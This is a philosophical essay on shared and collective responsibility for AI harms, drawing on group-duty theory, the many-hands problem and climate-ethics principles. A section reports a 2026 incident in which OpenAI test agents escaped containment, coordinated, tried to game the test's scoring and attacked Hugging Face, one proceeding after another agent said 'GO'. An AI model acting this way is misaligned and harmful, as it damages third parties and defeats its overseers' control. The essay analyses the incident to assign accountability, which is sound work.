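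Schmid also describes an example by Sara Rachel Chant that resembles a race between companies. Three people are pointing guns at one another while a child nearby is dying of thirst. The child will live if each gives up the last sip from a flask, but anyone who lowers a gun may get shot. Chant argues that none of the three is individually responsible for the child's death, but together they are. Schmid asks what makes the failure their own, given that they are not a group agent. An individualist could answer that the three can still talk. Each could offer to lower the gun on the count of three, and anyone who never suggests it has failed in an ordinary personal duty.

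### Duties to organise

Stephanie Collins develops that answer into a theory in *Group Duties*, which classifies groups by whether their members share goals and whether they have a procedure for making decisions. A state such as the United Kingdom has a procedure and can have duties. Environmentalists share goals but have no procedure, and the affluent have neither. Collins thinks that only groups with a procedure can have duties, and that when we say other groups ought to do something, we should be talking about what their members ought to do. *Group Duties Without Decision-Making Procedures* (2020) disputes this restriction.

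The duties of a group's members depend on whether they share a goal. Suppose two developers could each give an outside laboratory their records of near-accidents, and the laboratory can spot a dangerous pattern only if it has both sets. If each expects the other to refuse, handing over its own records would achieve nothing. In a group without shared goals, Collins asks each member to do the best thing given what the others will probably do, so both developers may keep their records and the pattern goes unnoticed. If they share the goal of preventing accidents, each should do its part, presuming that the other will too, and the laboratory gets both sets.

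Rivals who share no goal can still have a duty to act. Collins argues in *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties* that when a task requires a group able to act and no such group exists, individuals can have a duty to take steps towards forming one. Either developer could offer to hand over its records if the other does the same. For all the frontier developers, the steps might include proposing a joint body and giving it real authority. Once formed, that body could have duties of its own. What a company owes if its rivals refuse is a further question.

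The duty to organise seems stronger for developers than for Held's passengers, who did not cause the beating, because developers make the models that create the risk. Kahn, in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, applies Collins's idea to the kind of structural injustice Young described. She argues that people who are likely to contribute to such injustice have a precautionary duty to act now to prevent their own contribution. An AI company that expects to add to a danger therefore has a reason to organise that a bystander lacks.

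### Joint duties

Schwenkenbecher's five strangers at the car crash hold their duty together without being a group agent. List also accepts that two people can carry a sofa downstairs together without creating a third agent who carries it. In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher recalls a trail ride when her friend Jane fell badly, and she and the only other rider, Alice, stopped to help. She proposes looking first at what people in such a situation know, and only then at what kind of group they form.

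A good reason not to reduce a joint duty to conditional promises is that everyone could keep the promises without anyone helping. Suppose each rider's only duty was to help if the other did. If both had ridden on, neither would have broken that duty, even though Jane was still lying on the trail. In the same way, every frontier developer could sincerely promise to pause if all the others do, and none would ever have to. Schwenkenbecher avoids this result because the riders have a duty to help Jane, which neither would have met by riding on. Collins also avoids it, because she describes a duty to take the first steps that does not depend on what anyone else has done.

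However, Schwenkenbecher's conditions are demanding. The frontier developers cannot yet act jointly in her sense if they lack a common goal or do not believe that the others will do their part. They may therefore need to fulfil the duty Collins describes before they can have the one Schwenkenbecher describes.

The philosopher Bill Wringe would extend collective obligations even to humanity as a whole. He separates who has an obligation from who must act on it, so humanity can have an obligation that only individuals can act on. This makes sense of the feeling that "we" ought to do something about AI. But it gives little guidance to a farmer with no influence over the technology, and an individualist will say that only what each person ought to do matters in practice.

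### If groups are not literally agents

Suppose the individualists are right, and neither a company nor an industry can have a duty. Premise (4) would then need different wording:

(4*) When it takes several people acting together to prevent such a wrong, each person well placed to help ought to take reasonable steps towards a joint effort to prevent it, and to do their part once enough others will do theirs.

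Lewis could accept this, because it doesn't make anyone responsible for somebody else's conduct. With the first three premises, it supports a slightly different conclusion, that the people who together can prevent unsafe deployment each have a duty to help prevent it. At the single company, these people include the directors who can stop a release and the engineers who can warn them. Among the frontier developers, they include the chief executives, who can call one another. The farmer has no such duty unless he can do something useful without an unreasonable burden.

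The new wording loses some of what French and List wanted. French can say that a company's promise to test its models still binds the company after the people who made it have left, but an individualist has to say that the new chief executive took on the promise with the job, as a new doctor takes on a retired doctor's patients. This seems plausible, although it makes the duty depend on someone filling that role.

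More seriously, (4*) implies that if every director and engineer took all reasonable steps and the company still released a dangerous model, nobody failed in a duty. Such cases are probably rarer than they seem, because somebody could usually have noticed that the procedures were bad and tried to change them.

The premise also requires only reasonable steps, so some people may do everything they owe and still not prevent the harm, like the passenger who asked for help and got none. Until someone makes the first proposal, everyone can tell themselves that someone better placed is about to make it.

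## The objection that shared responsibility belongs to no one

An old complaint about shared duties is that what is everybody's business is nobody's. Someone who makes this complaint can accept premise (4), that several agents may share a duty and each owe a part, but still worry that telling them so does harm, because fewer of them will act and each can blame the others afterwards. The complaint has a moral form about guilt, an organisational form about large institutions, and a psychological form about how people behave when somebody else could act.

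### If everyone is guilty

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt made the moral version of this objection in *Organized Guilt and Universal Responsibility* (1945). The Nazis had drawn so many Germans into their crimes that it was hard to tell the guilty from the rest, and she wrote that where all are guilty, no one can be judged. In a 1968 lecture, *Collective Responsibility*, she added that Germans who declared after the war that they were all guilty had sounded noble but had mostly helped the real culprits escape blame.

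Arendt still believed in collective responsibility. She thought that guilt belongs only to people who took part in a wrong, but that members of a political community can be responsible for what the community did without them. A new government has to answer for its predecessor's crimes even if the new ministers opposed them.

Her warning applies to a chief executive who responds to an accident by saying that society as a whole must do better. The central argument does not excuse him, because a shared duty does not imply shared guilt. Suppose one of Schwenkenbecher's five strangers at the car crash agrees to call the ambulance but never does, and the driver dies. All five had a duty to save him, but the four who did their parts are not to blame for his death.

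### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the organisational form of this objection, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. It is unfair to blame whoever is at the top if that person could not have known what was happening, and blaming everyone ignores the difference between the official who designed a policy and the clerk who typed it. Thompson preferred to hold officials personally responsible for what they helped to cause, unless they acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. He rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

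The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The causes included programming errors, poor testing, missing hardware protections and obscure error messages. Many people had contributed, and each could point to someone else. Nissenbaum described three other obstacles to accountability: programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

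When many people contribute to a harm, blame is harder to assign, but some of them may still deserve it. With good records, an investigator can often establish who skipped a test and who ignored a complaint. It is more difficult when four people each make a small mistake and a patient dies. None of the four seems to deserve blame for a death, so it helps if the company can be held responsible for it, as List argued about the ferry disaster.

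### Witnesses who wait

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested the psychological form of this objection in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone in a room and joined a discussion over an intercom, in which the other voices were recordings. One voice described having seizures, then began to choke and ask for help. Some students believed that they alone could hear it, while others believed that one or four more people could.

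| Listeners, including the student | Students who sought help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one listener would, if each acted independently |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Every student who expected no one else to help eventually reported the emergency, but only 62% of those in the largest group did. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. The students who failed to act weren't indifferent, and many had trembling hands when the experimenter came in. They could not tell whether someone else had already gone for help.

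The last column is calculated from Darley and Latané's results, not observed, since each session had only one real listener. It shows that individuals can become much less likely to help without leaving the victim worse off. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping, the victim is about as likely to get help as from one person with an 85% chance.

Evidence from real streets is even more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

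This weakens the general claim that shared responsibility leads to inaction. However, a street fight is easy to recognise, and bystanders can see whether anyone has stepped in. An engineer who notices a strange entry in a log is more like the student with the intercom. She may not know whether it matters, who else has seen it, or whether a colleague has already reported it. Her colleagues' choices may not be independent, because one reassuring message from a manager could lead all of them to do nothing.

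### Machines that learn

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a further problem, because we normally hold people responsible only for what they can control, and control requires some ability to predict. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system that keeps learning from new patients, and after a year it follows a pattern nobody programmed and misses a tumour. If neither the manufacturer nor the hospital could have predicted this, Matthias thinks neither can fairly be blamed. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

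One reply is that the gap is an illusion. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but he knows enough to be at fault. Likewise, a manufacturer is at fault if it knows its system will change unpredictably and sells it without any means of checking it. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap opens depends on human choices and practices, not on how complex the technology is. A manufacturer that must answer for whatever its system learns has a reason to sell only systems it can monitor.

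This doesn't remove every gap. A company might test carefully, monitor well and still cause a harm no one could have foreseen. But that can happen with a bridge or a vaccine too, and the victims may still receive compensation.

John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps may be welcome. When two patients need the last ventilator, whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, even if the choice was reasonable. Letting a machine decide could spare people that burden. The argument is plausible when every option is terrible and someone has to choose, but it would not excuse a company that had a safe alternative, such as waiting another month. Even if no one could be blamed for past harm, people would still have a duty to prevent future harm, because those who cannot predict what a machine will do have more reason to watch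 it.

### Where AI professionals place responsibility

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) report in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that people who work on AI often place responsibility elsewhere. They interviewed 44 AI professionals, including managers, data scientists, researchers, software engineers and a salesperson. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part in both years. They found participants through the public attendance lists of LinkedIn events about AI. Half lived in the United States and about three-quarters were men. Most interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and one researcher classified the answers by theme.

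Participants most commonly attributed problems such as bias to the data. The salesperson said in 2021 that people keep building "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody understands the whole or is accountable for it. Another participant called AI a collection of methods with no moral component that a government could use to track dissidents or a biologist could use to count whales. Some developers disagreed. One said they could not just close their eyes and blame the data, and another thought only developers knew enough about the data to remove the bias.

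The interviewers also asked about trade-offs, for example between accuracy and fairness. Participants consistently thought that someone outside their own institutions should decide. One senior specialist in AI policy saw his job as telling others that they faced a choice, without blaming them for whichever option they chose. At least one participant had acted differently in practice, blocking their own company's project to automate a university's scholarship decisions for the government.

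This looks very much like the problem of many hands, described by people inside it. The evidence is limited, though, because the sample was not meant to be representative, Anthis and colleagues do not report how many people gave each answer, and what people tell an interviewer may differ from what they do at work. The interviews also took place before companies commonly let AI agents work unsupervised for days.

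### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 involves all of these problems. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' conduct with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

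The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and METR estimates that 700 of them joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning suggests they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so they could pass off cheating as a real solution. They were trying to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain. Many were working on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

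OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

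The main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained it, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Some of the agents' messages resemble diffusion of responsibility. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not permit harm to Hugging Face. It paused, then continued after another agent with no authority over it posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part. But an agent cannot compensate Hugging Face or appear in court, so we still have to ask which people should answer for the attack.

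### Who was answerable for what

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to how companies and officials have described the incident. It argues that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than on the test environment and management's decisions may end up making OpenAI's defence for it. OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed", which is true, but people had directed the test.

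The published accounts allow a rough division of the work:

| Task | Who had it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | ExploitGym's outside creators, and the OpenAI staff who chose the settings | Some tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI let agents work on them for an extremely long time |
| Training the model | OpenAI's training staff | Training sometimes rewarded cheating |
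| Containing the agents | OpenAI's infrastructure and security staff, and an outside software supplier | The agents used previously unknown flaws to get out |
| Supervising the run | OpenAI's evaluation and safety staff | OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| Detecting and stopping trouble | The team that saw the first signs, the on-call staff and the leaders above them | Warnings did not reach everyone who needed them, and the run on 27 June continued |
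| Protecting Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own staff | Its software also had flaws |

ExploitGym's creators bear little responsibility, because they had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The software supplier was responsible for fixing its product once it learned of the flaws, but it had no control over the agents. Hugging Face owes its customers good security, but weak security would not excuse a break-in.

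OpenAI is answerable for the rest because it trained the model, chose to run the test with fewer safeguards and could have stopped it. Many people were involved, but nearly all worked for OpenAI, which could have organised them differently. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the chief executive of Hugging Face said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI could still have been careless.

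Matthias's argument at most partly excuses OpenAI. Nobody could have predicted that 700 agents would attack this particular company, but by 27 June responders knew that agents were communicating and moving through a network in ways OpenAI had not intended. They did not need to predict the next step to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary says "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits a failure of duty.

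Individuals are harder to judge. The on-call staff must answer for their advice on 27 June, but they may be partly excused if nobody had told them what the other team saw in May. Whoever decided which tests to monitor must explain why they left these out. Senior managers must answer for the lack of a reliable way to pass on warnings. OpenAI's account describes roles without naming the people who held them, so outsiders can't say much more about individual responsibility.

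OpenAI is also the main source of information about its own mistakes. METR took no payment and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' work, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. Official investigators may learn more. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had allowed the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

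### Giving each task to someone

The natural reply to the whole objection is that people who share a duty must divide it into particular tasks, with a named person answerable for each. For a similar reason, first-aid instructors teach people to point at one person and tell her to call an ambulance. If you shout "Somebody call an ambulance!" to a crowd, everyone may wait for someone else to do it.

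This would probably have helped in May. If one person at OpenAI had been responsible for collecting every report of agents reaching the internet without permission, the leaders who responded in July might have understood the problem. OpenAI could also have required a named person to confirm that the monitors were on before each test began. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

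An alert is useless if the person who receives it lets the run continue. This is roughly what happened on 27 June, when on-call staff were already responsible for responding. They also needed the earlier warnings, clear authority to stop the run and a rule for cases of doubt. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an improvement because an unsure responder no longer has to prove there is danger.

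But a rule can fail too. California alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, either the new rule did not cover the alert or the people responsible did not follow it in time. An automatic stop might have worked better than making another person responsible.

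Naming people can also produce scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system that the operator had little control over. A junior engineer on a night shift could easily become one. To prevent this, the people who assign tasks must be answerable for giving each person enough time, information and power, and for any important task they forget to assign. In a company, these people are the chief executive and the board.

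No list of tasks will cover everything, so the shared duty still matters after everyone has a job. If the stranger who agreed to call the ambulance finds that her phone is dead, the others aren't excused because calling was her task. Likewise, an engineer who sees a danger that nobody has been assigned to handle should report it and make sure that somebody takes it on.

Assigning tasks is much easier inside one company than between several. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI, which had known for weeks that its agents were misbehaving, did not know whom they had attacked. The two companies took three more days to put these facts together, and no manager had authority over both. Other companies face the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed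 that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Companies can agree to share warnings, or governments can require them to, but either way someone has to decide who should take on which tasks.

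## Principles for dividing the responsibility

Nobody has the authority to assign tasks to every company, regulator and user of AI, as a manager does within one company, so these parties need a principle for dividing the responsibility. Each has a reason to prefer the principle that gives it the least to do. NUS's *Responsibility for AI* (2026), a roundtable paper from Singapore, notes that developers may want to limit their liability, while businesses that deploy AI try to minimise their responsibility for things outside their control.

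Climate ethicists have dealt with a similar dispute for decades, because states, companies and households disagree about who should cut emissions and who should pay. Persson and Hedlund take five principles from that debate and ask what each would imply for AI, without arguing that any one is best. They apply all five to individuals, companies and states within a single scheme, although they admit that the needs or abilities of such different parties are hard to compare.

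Suppose a welfare office buys software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud. The software often flags honest people whose working hours change from week to week, and the office then stops their payments. The supplier, the office, its caseworkers and the claimants could each help prevent this.

### Five principles from climate ethics

Under the principle of effectiveness, responsibility goes to whoever can achieve the most with it. The supplier can correct the software once for every office that uses it, while a claimant can only appeal against the decision in her own case. Persson and Hedlund conclude that large companies, international organisations and rich governments should probably take on more than most individuals. They leave open whether excluding individuals completely would be even more effective, a question environmental ethicists still dispute. They also warn that an efficient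 arrangement will fail if the people in it think it grossly unfair. A supplier that had to prevent every wrongful flag, including those caused by the office's own typing errors, might simply stop selling the software.

Equality can mean that everyone has the same share of the responsibility. The philosopher Peter Singer has proposed this as the natural starting point for climate duties, from which people should depart only for good reasons. With AI, one good reason is that a claimant cannot inspect the supplier's code. Persson and Hedlund agree that strict equality is not an option while people differ so much in knowledge, power and money.

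Equality can also mean dividing responsibility in whatever way spreads the risks and benefits of AI most evenly. This might require very unequal shares, since a few good engineers could reduce wrongful flags faster than a large committee. But Persson and Hedlund expect that involving more kinds of people would make the results fairer, because they would bring more perspectives. For example, a claimant who works irregular shifts might notice the flaw before any engineer.

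Desert usually concerns the past. In climate ethics, for example, many people think that whoever caused the pollution should clean it up. Persson and Hedlund adapt this to the future by asking who is creating risks or potential benefits. The supplier is creating a risk to claimants, so it has a greater responsibility even before anyone loses a payment. Creating benefits is a less obvious reason for greater responsibility. It makes sense only if responsibility is partly a reward, and Persson and Hedlund think it can be, because it brings influence. They recognise that this puts desert in conflict with equality, since the people who create most of the risks and benefits already have most of the influence.

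Persson and Hedlund define need as vulnerability to the effects of AI, and the principle could give the most vulnerable people either more responsibility or less. If everyone must look after herself, the most vulnerable have to do the most. For example, a claimant who will lose her home if the payments stop would have to check the office's records every week. Writers on climate more often hold that people who are already badly off should do less. Under a third version, adapted from Karl Marx, those most able to guide AI should do so for the benefit of those most vulnerable to it. This version combines need with ability and seems the most reasonable of the three.

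Ability includes money, control and political influence as well as knowledge, and the knowledge need not be technical. Someone who understands benefit law may be as useful to the welfare office as a programmer. Ability limits all the other principles, because nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. Persson and Hedlund consider the reverse idea, that being able to do something creates a duty to do it. This is false as a general rule, especially for technology, but they find it more plausible once people agree that a task needs doing and ask only who should do it. Even then the duty needs a limit. An engineer who could find the flaw in the welfare software could probably find flaws in a hundred other systems too, and a duty to check them all would take up all her time.

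### Responsibility and influence

Persson and Hedlund argue that those who are given responsibility must also be given influence. They imagine an organisation whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for the finances but forbids it to make financial decisions, which they call both immoral and irrational. A welfare office would do the same if it made caseworkers responsible for the software's wrongful flags but did not let them overrule it.

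They draw a further, more doubtful conclusion that if responsibility brings influence, giving vulnerable people more of it is a way to empower them, and giving them less may become an excuse to ignore them. They therefore hesitate to copy the climate rule that people in need should do less. Cutting emissions is mostly a burden, but helping to guide AI also gives people a say in how it develops.

However, people can have influence without responsibility. A claimant can have the right to see her data, appeal to a human being and vote for a representative on the office's oversight panel, without having a duty to improve the software. Persson and Hedlund are probably right that officials sometimes use a person's lack of responsibility as an excuse to exclude her, but giving her those rights would solve that problem more directly. Their own remedy could also go wrong if the office made claimants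 responsible for keeping their income records accurate, then gave them a website that crashes whenever they try. People should therefore get influence before responsibility, or at least at the same time.

Their other main claim is that ability can change. If someone has a strong moral reason to take on a responsibility but lacks the ability, she may have a duty to learn, and others may have a duty to help her. For example, the welfare office could pay for a claimants' group to hire a statistician. Persson and Hedlund suggest that perhaps everyone shares the duty to help, but they emphasize governments and other institutions, which can pay for training and advice.

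Those who lack the ability to meet a responsibility have a duty to acquire it if they reasonably can, as a ministry usually can and a claimant with two jobs often cannot. Without this duty, a government that never hired anyone who understood AI would have no duty to regulate it, and a developer could reduce its own responsibility by dismissing its safety staff.

### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

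In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young gave four considerations that people who share responsibility for an unjust social process can use to work out what each of them should do.

Power is the influence someone has over the process. It resembles ability, and by this principle we would expect more from the supplier of the welfare software, or from the minister who ordered its purchase, than from a caseworker.

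None of Persson and Hedlund's principles fully captures privilege, which means benefiting from the process. A shareholder in the supplier may know nothing about software and have created very little of the risk. Yet he receives a dividend from a product that leaves other people without rent money, and he can afford to give up some of it. It seems fair to ask more of him than of someone who gains nothing.

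Here, people have an interest if they stand to gain from a change. She therefore concludes that the victims of an injustice share responsibility for ending it. Garment workers, for example, have the greatest interest in better factories, and outsiders who try to help without them may make matters worse. She doesn't blame the workers for their conditions, which makes the conclusion less harsh than it sounds. Still, everyone else could use it as an excuse. It is more defensible as a reason for outsiders to let victims lead than as a reason for victims to do most of the work.

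People have collective ability when they already belong to an organisation that can act. A union of caseworkers could quickly refuse to stop payments based only on the software's output, while ten thousand claimants who have never met would first have to find one another. This principle is especially useful for AI because it directs attention to existing bodies, such as professional associations, churches, pension funds and universities.

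*Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that Young regarded the responsibility she described as political rather than moral or legal, so these grounds need some care in an argument about moral duties. But if power or privilege affects what people owe politically, it is hard to see why it would not also affect what they owe morally. These grounds can therefore help settle how large a part each agent owes under premise (4).

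### What 272 experts thought

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, indicates how people who work on AI risk would divide the responsibility. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries. They gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds. Panellists rated only the risks they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental damage to 163 for lack of transparency.

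The panel estimated that, if companies and governments carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With pragmatic, cost-effective safety measures, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 remained above 5%. The estimates fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers or states. If these figures are even roughly right, the level of risk depends considerably on whether somebody takes those measures.

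These estimates may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much stricter threshold of about 800 million deaths.

The panel also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for each risk, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI on nearly all the risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. People who are affected by AI but don't use it received only 2 or 3 for most risks, despite their vulnerability. One expert wrote that such people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

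Some panellists disagreed. One rated regulators minimally responsible for fraud, comparing them to judges, who must hold criminals to account but are not responsible for the crimes. Another thought that users should bear more responsibility for discrimination than developers of general-purpose AI. This expert argued that if we blamed knife makers for stabbings, they would end up selling only blunt knives.

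Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not resolve them. The panel was also mostly judging other people's duties. Nearly 70% of those who reported an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, compared with 4% at frontier AI companies and 5% in government. That doesn't make the panel wrong, but a panel of chief executives might have assigned more responsibility to users.

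The ratings also depend on how each expert weighed the three parts of the study's definition of responsibility, which are obligation, capability and causal influence. For example, an expert might give a regulator 5 for obligation, 4 for capability and 1 for causal influence, and a developer 4, 5 and 5. If she averages the three, the developer scores 4.7 and the regulator 3.3. If she considers only obligation, the regulator scores higher. If she gives a citizen 3, 1 and 1, the citizen is "moderately" responsible on obligation alone but averages 1.7. The survey asked for a single rating, so nobody can tell how the real experts weighed the parts.

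Capability is very close to the principle of ability, and causal influence is close to Persson and Hedlund's version of desert. Equality and need are not separate parts of the definition, although an expert could consider them when judging obligation. Participants had to apply something like ability and desert, so the study is not independent evidence that these are the right principles. It is more useful as evidence about who has the skills and resources to reduce each risk, which anyone who accepts the principle of ability needs to know.

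### Releasing a model that can break into hospitals

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws in common software and writing programs to exploit them. The developer could release it to everyone today, or first give the makers of the vulnerable software three months to use the model and repair what it finds. A cloud provider would run the model and sell access to it. A group of hospitals wants to use it to check its own systems, and a regulator can delay the release. One of the hospitals' patients has never heard of the model.

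The table shows roughly how much of the responsibility for preventing attacks each party would have under each principle.

| Principle | Developer | Cloud provider | Business user (hospital group) | Regulator | Citizen (patient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Large: one decision affects every user | Medium: can cut off attackers who use its service | Medium: can protect its own systems | Large: one rule can bind many developers | Very small |
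| Equality, as equal shares | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Desert, by risk created | Large: made the model | Medium: runs the model for customers | Small, unless it uses the model carelessly | Very small: did not make or sell the model | None |
| Need, if the vulnerable do more | Small | Small | Large: an attack could close its wards | Small | Large: could lose treatment or privacy |
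| Need, if the vulnerable do less | Large | Large | Small | Large | Small |
| Ability | Large: knows the model and can withhold it | Medium: can check customers and watch for attacks | Medium: can install repairs and keep backups | Large, if it has expert staff | Small: can protect her own devices |

The developer has a large share of the responsibility under effectiveness, desert, ability and the version of need that protects vulnerable people. It also has a large share under privilege, because it expects to profit from the release. Only equal shares and the rule that everyone looks after herself lead to a different answer, and under both the patient would have to prevent an attack on a hospital network she cannot see. We can therefore conclude that the developer owes more than the hospitals or the patient without deciding which of the other principles is correct.

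The regulator is a harder case because it can do a great deal but did not create the risk. A taxpayer might ask why the public should pay for checking a private company's product. The regulator could do the testing and charge the developer for it. Ability and effectiveness would then determine who does the work, and desert would determine who pays. Separating these two questions makes many apparent conflicts between the principles less serious.

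The cloud provider's share is harder to agree on. The provider did not train the model, but it earns money from each use and may be the first to see a customer attacking a hospital. Saeri and colleagues call the responsibility of such infrastructure providers "comparatively low" in one passage, but elsewhere include them among actors with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. They note that their category combined suppliers of data with suppliers of computing power, which may explain some of the confusion. People also disagree morally about how much a company owes when others misuse what it supplies. Monitoring customers closely enough to catch every attacker would mean reading a lot of innocent people's work.

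The hospitals' share of the responsibility depends on what they can do. One expert on the panel assigned primary responsibility for cyber risks to the organisations that deploy AI, because they run their own networks and respond when something goes wrong. This is reasonable for a large hospital group with a security team, but a rural clinic with one part-time technician may be unable to install the repairs in three months, even if it receives them on the first day. By Persson and Hedlund's reasoning, others then have a duty to help it. The developer could send engineers or pay for them, and the regulator could make this a condition of release.

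Equality, in the sense of spreading risks evenly, also matters here. If the developer gives early access only to the largest software companies, big hospitals may be well protected by the release date while clinics that use obscure software are not, and attackers could then target those clinics. A fair plan would include the makers of that software in the three months of early access, even though each protects fewer patients and a plan based strictly on effectiveness might leave them out.

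The patient has no duty to stop the release, but she may have small duties, such as not sharing her password for the hospital's website. She also has a claim to some say in how much risk the developer and regulator accept on her behalf. A patients' organisation could represent her at the regulator's hearing. If it has the staff and money to do this, its collective ability gives it a responsibility that she does not have alone.

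The principles don't settle whether three months is long enough, or how much profit the developer must give up to make an attack slightly less likely. People who agree on every entry in the table could still disagree about how much more the developer owes than the cloud provider.

The developer's share under the principle of effectiveness also depends on its competitors. If a rival will release an equally capable model next month, waiting three months may protect the hospitals for only one month. Releasing its own model now would still add to the risk, so under the principle of desert the developer would have a reason to wait even if waiting achieved very little.

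## What AI companies owe when their rivals do not hold back

A developer that delays a dangerous model while a rival releases one loses customers and may protect few people. The rival can reason the same way, so both may release too early even though each would prefer that both wait. This collective action problem may excuse a company from some of what it would otherwise owe, but a company could also use it to excuse almost anything.

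### Why races make companies careless

Companies usually have selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that these pressures are weaker for AI. A hospital can't easily tell how safe a diagnostic system is before buying it. Many harms fall on people who are not customers, such as defendants whom a court's software wrongly rates as dangerous. And a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would cost far more than that.

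Competition weakens these pressures further if being first is valuable. When one company cuts its testing to move faster, the others fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Once they have all cut testing, they are in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but Askell and colleagues think these companies don't race like this because regulation, liability and customers already make them bear more of the cost of failure. They admit that being first is not always an advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

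*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. If *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

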